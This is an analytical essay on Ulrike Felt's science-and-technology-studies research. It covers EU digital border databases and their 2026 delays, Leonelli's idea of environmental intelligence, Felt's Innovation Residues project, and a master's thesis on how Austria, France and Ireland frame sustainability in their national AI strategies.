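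Before the trial produced any results, the agency had already presented it as part of the vision. It advertised the trial as "testing the borders of the future" and placed it on a timeline that led to the finished system, so the trial looked like a step towards that system and hardly like a chance to reconsider it. The result then made the vision more believable. But a trial of scanners can only show that border guards are able to take fingerprints quickly and accurately, which does not answer the objection that recording every visitor is disproportionate.

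The real test of interoperability came after the decision to introduce it. In 2019, the year the laws passed, an official called it "a big test" and added that "now we have to see what comes out". Trauttmansdorff and Felt therefore describe the Schengen area as a laboratory in which the agency tries out systems on people at the border while the effects are still uncertain.

Trauttmansdorff and Felt have strong evidence for how the agency's leaders talked, and the pilot shows that real work accompanied this talk. Their evidence on how far the agency led is weaker, because national experts working there tended to say that they only carried out orders, which fits badly with the idea of a vanguard. They rely partly on an earlier study by Simon Sontowski for the pilot's role in rescuing the plan.

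Trauttmansdorff and Felt make their largest inference when they move from the vision to its effects on people at the border. They write that the systems turn migrants into abstract objects and can breed indifference towards them, but their material comes from officials and professionals, and they did not observe the databases in daily use. They acknowledge that the real infrastructure is messy and contested, and they call for research on how errors in the data affect people.

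Trauttmansdorff has continued this work alone. The book *The Digital Transformation of the European Border Regime* (2024) extends the study of eu-LISA, and *Against interoperability?* (Trauttmansdorff, 2025) examines the disputes over connecting the databases. Its attention to these disputes usefully corrects the first article, in which the shared vision seems to leave little room for opponents.

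### Room to change the design

Vienna's residents had some influence, mostly marginal. They could suggest a digital service, vote for one, or decline to use the shared electric cars. Declining gives residents power because a car-sharing scheme fails without drivers. It does not let them choose what the city tries next, although most can vote in city elections. Smart4Health probably gave its users more influence, since its developers had to give reasons when they turned down a user's request.

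Institutions have the most influence over the EU's digital borders. Member states help to direct the agency, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament can amend or delay them. Companies meet the agency at its industry events. Asylum seekers, visa applicants and visitors supply the data but have no comparable role. One official told Trauttmansdorff and Felt that the agency's staff "materialize the needs of the European citizens", but the people in most of these databases are not EU citizens and cannot vote in European elections. EU law lets them ask to see and correct their data, which may fix an entry but does not change the system. They can avoid using the system only by staying away.

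The events of 2026 show who can delay the EU's digital border systems. Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that full use of the EES was due after a 150-day grace period ended on 6 September. Airlines had warned of congested terminals and missed connections. According to Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, officials in Brussels had insisted that there would be no extension, then informally allowed nine countries to delay with no end date. In August, the EU also postponed ETIAS indefinitely because of technical failures in the EES, according to Corry (2026) in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*. ETIAS still had no launch date by mid-October, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a start in 2026 unlikely.

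The delay showed that the transformation was less unstoppable than the agency's speakers had suggested. Governments won extra time after the travel industry complained, though the timing alone does not prove that the industry's pressure caused the delay. Visitors may benefit from shorter queues in the meantime, but a later deadline does not advance their interest in having the EU store less data about them.

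## Artificial intelligence, its environmental costs and national AI strategies

Felt has published far less on artificial intelligence than on digital health. Academia Europaea's selection of her publications from 2015 to 2025 has about forty entries, and only one names AI in its title. That article, "Environmental Intelligence?! On the Consequences of Sidelining the Materiality of AI", appeared in *Harvard Data Science Review* on 31 October 2025. The University of Vienna lists Felt as its sole author.

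No title in the selection mentions AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) or catastrophic risk. Judging by the titles, Felt's published interest in AI concerns what the technology is made of and what it leaves behind. The talks the university lists for late 2025 dealt with digital health, responsible health innovation and the ignored residues of innovation. She could have discussed AI risk in an interview or in an article on another subject, but the titles give no grounds for attributing to her any view on whether advanced AI could escape human control, including the view that the danger is small.

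### Environmental intelligence

The first two words of Felt's title come from Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Munich. In *Environmental Intelligence*, Leonelli (2025) argues that people have long understood AI as an attempt to rationalise and mechanise human ingenuity, and so to rise above nature and its apparent limits. She proposes an alternative, environmental intelligence, which is the effort to develop digital technology and data-intensive algorithms that "sustain and enhance life on this planet". She hopes this change in the philosophy of AI will encourage responsible and sustainable technology that serves the public interest.

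The definition covers a system's purpose but not how it works. The same kind of neural network could forecast floods or search for new oil fields, and only the flood forecasting would clearly qualify. The definition also changes what counts as progress. If the aim of AI is to match or surpass human abilities, a model that scores higher on a test is an improvement regardless of the resources it consumes, whereas that consumption can count against it if the aim is to sustain life.

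In *Environmental Intelligence* (2026), a talk in Bucharest, Leonelli accepted that technology can worsen environmental problems and social inequality as well as ease them, and she does not assume that good aims guarantee good results. Her practical example was Pianeta Lab in Italy, where an NGO and a public science laboratory in Munich offer skills, contacts and help with advocacy to communities working on social and environmental problems. So she also wants to change who takes part in developing the technology.

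The journal published Leonelli's article with 13 commentaries, according to *Environmental Intelligence* (Anand, 2025), an announcement from the Ethical Data Initiative, where she is research director. Felt's article is almost certainly one of them, since it appeared in the same issue and has Leonelli's term in its title. Felt adds a question mark and an exclamation mark to the term, which suggests some doubt about it. The rest of her title points to the reason, which is that people sideline the *materiality* of AI, meaning the physical things it consists of and depends on, such as chips, buildings, electricity and water.

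Leonelli and Felt both want the environment to matter more in discussions of AI, but Leonelli's definition of environmental intelligence is based on purpose, while Felt is concerned with materials, and this can lead to different judgements. A model that predicts where forests are likely to burn fits Leonelli's definition well, but it still needs chips and a data centre, perhaps in a region that is short of water and far from the forest. The definition can take account of the people living there, because sustaining life on the planet includes life near the data centre. But whoever applies it has to remember to consider them, and may think this unnecessary when the model's purpose is admirable.

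Leonelli replied to the commentaries in "Let Us Rescue Intelligence from Anti-Human AI", which she cites in the summary of her Milan lecture, *Environmental Intelligence* (2026). She evidently wants to keep the word "intelligence" and change what people mean by it. Felt's title raises a problem that a new meaning cannot solve alone, because the hardware stays the same whatever people call the system.

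### What innovations leave behind

Felt's interest in materials is central to Innovation Residues, the project she leads from January 2023 to December 2027. Its full title refers to "caring for our longue-durée environmental futures", using a historians' term for developments over very long periods. This time scale matters for digital technology because pollution from mining the metals for an AI model's chips can last for generations, even though a company may replace the model within a year.

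In a call for conference papers, Felt, Regen and colleagues define innovation residues as the "material, infrastructural, and epistemic left-behinds of innovations". For AI, a discarded processor would be a material residue, and a power line to a closed data centre would be an infrastructural one. An epistemic residue remains in what people know or how they classify things. For example, a model trained on old hospital records may keep using a diagnosis that doctors have abandoned.

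A government that judged innovation by its residues would, before deciding how many data centres it wants, ask what an expansion of AI will leave behind, for how long and in whose neighbourhood, and who will look after it. The answers could then affect how much it builds. Normally, a government would start with the expected benefits, decide how many data centres it wants, and then look for ways to limit the damage.

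Governments have reasons to avoid this order. In *Residues that matter*, Felt argues that talk of competitiveness, sovereignty and resilience has led societies to pursue innovation as an existential necessity. A country that believes it must innovate to survive will tend to treat the waste as unavoidable. Felt responds by developing "arts of noticing", ways of paying attention to what accumulates while people look at the next innovation. She wants responsible innovation to include long-term care for these remains, as well as careful choices at the start.

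The project's work comes closest to AI where it deals with data centres. In 2025, Felt and Carsten Horn, a member of her team, published two articles on the EU's *twin transition*, its policy of becoming digital and green together. One of them focuses on data centres. Other research in the project follows people who try to calculate and reduce the environmental damage from computing while the industry plans to expand AI. These studies concern AI only in part, because data centres also store family photographs and process bank payments. Findings about their environmental damage apply to AI only to the extent that the centres are built and run for AI.

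### Sustainability in three national AI strategies

A master's thesis from the same project directly addresses AI policy. In *(Re)framing Sustainability in National AI Strategies*, Maas (2026) examines how Austria, France and Ireland fit AI into their environmental commitments. Felt supervised the thesis, but its conclusions are Maas's own.

The thesis begins with a conflict between two EU goals: becoming a "world-class hub for AI" and reaching climate neutrality by 2050. Europe already has 15% of the world's data centres, second to the United States with 45%. Maas cites a forecast by the non-profit Beyond Fossil Fuels that their energy demand will grow by 160% by the end of the decade. Their carbon emissions could rise by up to 800% if fossil fuels meet the new demand. Maas considers this likely, but the emissions figure depends heavily on that condition. European electricity is currently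 relatively low in carbon, and the increase would be smaller if new wind or solar farms supplied part of the demand.

Besides electricity use, Maas counts the mining of minerals for chips, the fresh water that cools data centres and the disposal of old equipment among AI's environmental harms. Words such as "cloud" make these harms easy to forget. Maas also acknowledges that AI can make electricity grids and shipping routes more efficient and improve climate forecasts. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms has to be measured, and the thesis cites researchers who call for systematic and accurate measurements of AI's environmental effects.

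Maas analysed seven national strategy documents using an approach from Kristin Asdal and Hilde Reinertsen, who study documents as places where people define an issue, as tools that people work with, and as things that have effects of their own. For example, if a ministry's AI strategy describes the environment only in terms of electricity, officials who later use it to design a funding programme may ask applicants about electricity but not about water. Maas combined this approach with thematic analysis, which groups passages by recurring topics, and also looked for what the governments had left out or moved into footnotes.

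The thesis describes four ways in which the three governments make the expansion of AI appear compatible with environmental goals:

- Crowding out: they avoid mentioning AI's environmental effects where they can, and concentrate on other risks and priorities.
- Narrowing: when they do mention these effects, they usually mean energy use and carbon emissions, which leaves out mining, water and waste.
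- Presenting AI as a remedy: they emphasise that AI can raise efficiency and help countries adapt to climate change.
- Passing on responsibility: they rely on future technology or future policy to solve the present problem.

Each of these can be reasonable by itself, since carbon emissions are easier to compare than damage to rivers, and chips may well become more efficient. Together they are less reasonable, because readers learn what AI might save but see only part of the environmental harm it does, and nobody has to deal with that harm now. Leaving it to the future also creates a geography of responsibility in which the duty falls on future governments and on engineers who have yet to invent a solution.

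### Austria's strategy and its advisers

Austria's national AI documents present AI as a tool for environmental goals, much as Vienna's smart-city documents do with digital technology in general. The AI strategies are meant to combine a strong position in AI with the reputation of an ethical and sustainable country. This enthusiasm is notable because Austria has refused other technologies, a history that Felt's 2015 chapter on the country deals with. In 1978, for example, Austrians voted against starting up their first nuclear power plant. AI has met no comparable refusal in the strategies, possibly because it arrives through phones, offices and hospitals that people already use, which leaves voters no single plant to approve or reject.

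Maas also examined who advises the governments, comparing Austria's national AI advisory board, the KI-Beirat, with a French committee on generative AI and Ireland's AI Advisory Council. The members' professional and academic backgrounds indicate what kind of problem a government takes AI to be. A board of lawyers and software engineers, for example, is likely to notice unclear liability or poor security before it notices groundwater depletion.

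Membership helps show which expertise is present, but it is weak evidence of why other expertise is missing. Maas writes of identifying disciplines that are "purposefully deprioritised", but a list of members cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A government may have left out environmental scientists to avoid their objections, because it never thought of them, or because another body already advises it on climate. Minutes of the selection or interviews with the officials who chose the members could help distinguish these reasons.

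A short passage on the environment in an AI strategy also does not necessarily show avoidance, because the same government may treat data centres at length in an energy plan or a building law. The finding is strongest where a strategy discusses sustainability but leaves out most of the environmental costs. The government has then decided that the subject belongs in the document, so it cannot explain the gap by saying that another ministry is responsible.

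Maas concludes that these ways of framing AI enable the three countries to pursue two conflicting goals at once. The framing and the two goals occur together in the documents, but it is less certain that the goals depend on the framing, because governments often pursue conflicting aims without reconciling them on paper. A stronger test would compare these countries with one whose strategy sets out the full environmental costs. If that country approved just as many data centres, the wording would matter less than Maas supposes.

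### Visions and real dangers

A more general objection to studying AI through sociotechnical imaginaries is that a researcher can show who promotes a vision, which institutions adopt it and what it leaves out without finding out whether its predictions are correct. Maas opens by placing "massive hype" about AI beside "warnings of doom and extinction". Both are accounts of the future that a researcher could analyse in this way. But a warning that AI may cause human extinction can spread through speeches, gain government support and still be true.

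To judge such a warning, people need evidence about the AI systems themselves, including what they can do, how they behave when they have a chance to break rules, and whether safeguards stop them. The interests of those giving the warning matter in a more limited way. If a company would benefit from rules that burden its smaller competitors, readers have reason to check its claims about danger more carefully, but not to conclude that it invented the danger.

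The objection applies equally to claims about the environment, but here Maas has at least a partial answer. The thesis uses other researchers' work on energy, water, mining and waste to support its claim that digital technology causes damage, and uses the strategies to show how governments describe that damage. Evidence from outside the documents therefore supports the claim that something is missing from them. The same evidence does not establish that the EU's two goals are largely incompatible, which Maas takes as a starting point. That depends on how the damage compares with the environmental savings, which researchers have yet to measure properly.

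Felt's nuclear research shows that calling something an imaginary does not have to mean calling it unreal. Academia Europaea's list of her publications includes a 2018 chapter on imaginaries after Fukushima and on attempts at "containing the nuclear". A researcher can accept the 2011 reactor meltdowns as fact and study how people decide where the danger ends and who must live with it. Work on AI can be divided in the same way, with engineers and other scientists estimating how likely a harm is and STS scholars examining whose exposure to it counts.

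This approach can also help explain why some dangers receive more attention than others. Maas traces AI governance to the mid-to-late 2010s, when the spread of AI into areas such as health care, finance and public administration raised concerns about bias, opacity, accountability and concentrated power. Environmental damage is not among these early concerns, which may be one reason it still has a small place in national strategies. Governments may still be right to worry about biased decisions or about losing control of AI, and their only mistake may be leaving out its water use and waste.
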